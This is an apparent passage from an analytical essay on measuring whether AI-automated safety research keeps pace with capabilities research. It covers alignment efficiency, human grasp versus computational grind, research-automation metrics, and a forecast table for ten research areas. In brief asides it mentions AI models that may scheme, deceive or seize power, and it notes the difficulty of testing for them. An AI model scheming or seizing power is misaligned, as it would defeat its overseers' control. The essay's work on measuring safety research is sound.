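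One could define alignment efficiency in the same way, as the inverse of the resources needed to bring a given model down to a fixed failure rate on a fixed audit. Comparisons that don't hold the model and the result fixed can mislead. In the trial on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, Chen and colleagues report that the winning solution used about 2,400 training examples, compared with roughly 300,000 preference pairs for Tülu 3 and over 1.4 million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat. These figures don't establish a more than hundredfold improvement in efficiency, because the models were different, the early version of Opus had already had some alignment-relevant training, and its new training aimed at only ten failures.

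A properly controlled measure would be useful, but it would have two problems that the GPT-2 measure doesn't. First, a company needs to align its newest model, not an old one. Suppose research halves the cost of aligning any given model each year, but each year's new model is three times as hard to align as the last. Alignment efficiency then doubles every year, but the cost of aligning the newest model rises by 50% a year. Second, some of the most important results have never been achieved. For example, nobody has shown convincingly that a system much more capable than people isn't scheming, so there is no earlier cost to improve on.

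#### Whose effort falls?

In *From Grind to Grasp*, Sunehag (2026) gives a more general version of the idea. He defines a system's grasp of a task as the performance it can reach with different amounts of work, given the same information. A system with low grasp may still succeed by doing a lot of work, which he calls "grind".

When AI proves a result, human grasp of the subject may improve little. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that roughly 10,000 agents, using about 130 billion output tokens, had proved a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. By Sunehag's definition, the proof improves human grasp only if it gives readers ideas or methods that reduce their work on related problems. It may well have done so, since researchers were building on it within days, but the amount of computation doesn't show whether it did.

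The same test would be informative for alignment. Suppose agents fix deception in one model after 150 attempts. If the next model takes another 150, they have found a fix but don't understand the problem any better. If it takes 15, they have learned something reusable. Sunehag also warns that machine computation per improvement can rise while human effort per improvement falls. An alignment team could therefore become more efficient by one measure and less by the other, and should be judged by whichever of the two, computation or human effort, limits its progress.

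### Is safety keeping pace?

AI capabilities may soon improve faster. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that AI progress would accelerate, even with no growth in researchers or computing, if a one-point gain on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, raised AI research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that a one-point gain has raised productivity by about 9% since the launch of coding agents, and they think the figure is increasing. They stress that the data and the model are very uncertain. They also distinguish narrow capabilities, such as performance on AI research benchmarks, from broad ones that are useful in the wider economy. Safety research could fall behind even if only narrow capabilities accelerated, because those are enough to speed up the development of the next model.

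Chan and colleagues propose 14 metrics for tracking the automation of AI research. Three of them can compare safety with capabilities directly:

| Metric | What a company would compare | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| AI performance on research tasks | Improvement on safety tasks and on capabilities tasks | Most existing tests cover software engineering, and few are specific to safety |
| Trials of people, AI systems and mixed teams | How much AI helps with each kind of research | Expensive, and hard to compare over time because the participants change |
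| Staff surveys | Reported speed-ups in safety teams and in other teams | Researchers may misjudge how much faster they have become |

They recommend starting with the research tasks and the surveys, which take the least effort. A speed-up compares the time taken for the same piece of work, so safety and capabilities researchers don't need a common unit of output. But it measures only how fast teams work. In the example of the company with a new model every six months, a survey would correctly show that the safety team was 25% faster, but not whether it was doing enough.

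Another of their metrics could expose the undetected errors that worry Bowkis and colleagues. A company would take a random sample of agents' work, such as code and analyses of experiments, and record how closely people had reviewed it and how often defects were found later. If later defects were as common in closely reviewed work as in unreviewed work, review would not be achieving much. Chan and colleagues consider this harder for research papers than for code, because reasonable people disagree about what counts as a defect and some defects are found only years later.

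#### A forecast for ten research areas

*Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?*, a forecast from January 2026, asks which areas of research AI will speed up tenfold first. Its author rated five areas of safety and five of capabilities from 1 to 10 on seven factors, where 10 means easiest to speed up, and combined these ratings with others from three AI systems. Averaging the published ratings within each group gives the following:

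| Factor and its weight | Safety | Capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Clear feedback (2.5) | 3.4 | 7.5 |
| Limited by labour, not computing (2.5) | 8.1 | 4.5 |
| Engineering rather than insight (1.5) | 4.9 | 7.1 |
| Short tasks (1.0) | 5.5 | 5.6 |
| Companies' incentive to automate (0.5) | 4.0 | 9.1 |
| Low risk from scheming AI (0.4) | 1.2 | 8.6 |
| Available data (0.2) | 3.3 | 6.8 |
| Weighted average | 5.21 | 6.45 |

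The author therefore expects AI to speed up most capabilities research first. The main exception is improving the algorithms for models' initial training, which needs so much computing power that extra labour helps less. Alignment theory has the lowest rating of all ten areas, at 4.04.

The result depends heavily on feedback. If safety research had feedback as clear as capabilities research, its average would rise to 6.39, and the gap would almost vanish. If the ratings are right, better measurement of alignment would therefore be one of the most useful things safety researchers could work on. But the ratings are based on about a week's thought, and the author asks readers to take them lightly. They are also judgments on a scale of 1 to 10, so a gap of 1.24 points can't be converted into months.

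There are arguments for both a larger and a smaller gap. *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note written for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, suggests that alignment may lack tasks whose real outcomes researchers can safely observe. A company can test whether a model writes good software by letting it write some, but giving a model the chance to seize power would be an unsafe way to test whether it would do so. The argument for a smaller gap is that testing capabilities may become slower. If a model can do most tasks that take a week, finding out whether it can do tasks that take months may itself take a long time. Many safety tests could remain short, except those for failures that appear only after days of work.

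### Which unit for which decision

The decision to fund more agents depends on how much the next block of work is worth, so it requires a unit in which equal gains have equal value. Approving a release only requires comparing the risk with a limit, and judging whether research is keeping pace only requires comparing the date when safeguards are ready with the date when a model needs them. The last two conclusions therefore hold under many more changes of unit than the first.

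| Decision | Unit | Check it needs | Rescalings under which the conclusion survives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Funding more agents | Percentage points of total risk removed by the next block of work | Held-out audits after several different amounts of effort, and a search for unmeasured failures that may now dominate the risk | Multiplying by a positive constant or adding one, with costs and benefits converted to match. Taking logarithms can reverse the conclusion. |
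| Approving a release | Upper bound on the probability of serious harm, allowing for correlated evidence | Miss rates on planted flaws and planted research errors, and evidence from teams that use different methods and assumptions | Any order-preserving rescaling, if it applies to both the risk and the limit |
| Judging whether safety keeps pace | Months between a model's release and the completion of the safeguards it needs | A standard for adequate safeguards, fixed before the work begins, with the same auditor for old and new models | Any order-preserving rescaling of the safety and capability scores, if the required levels are converted too. The dates stay the same. |
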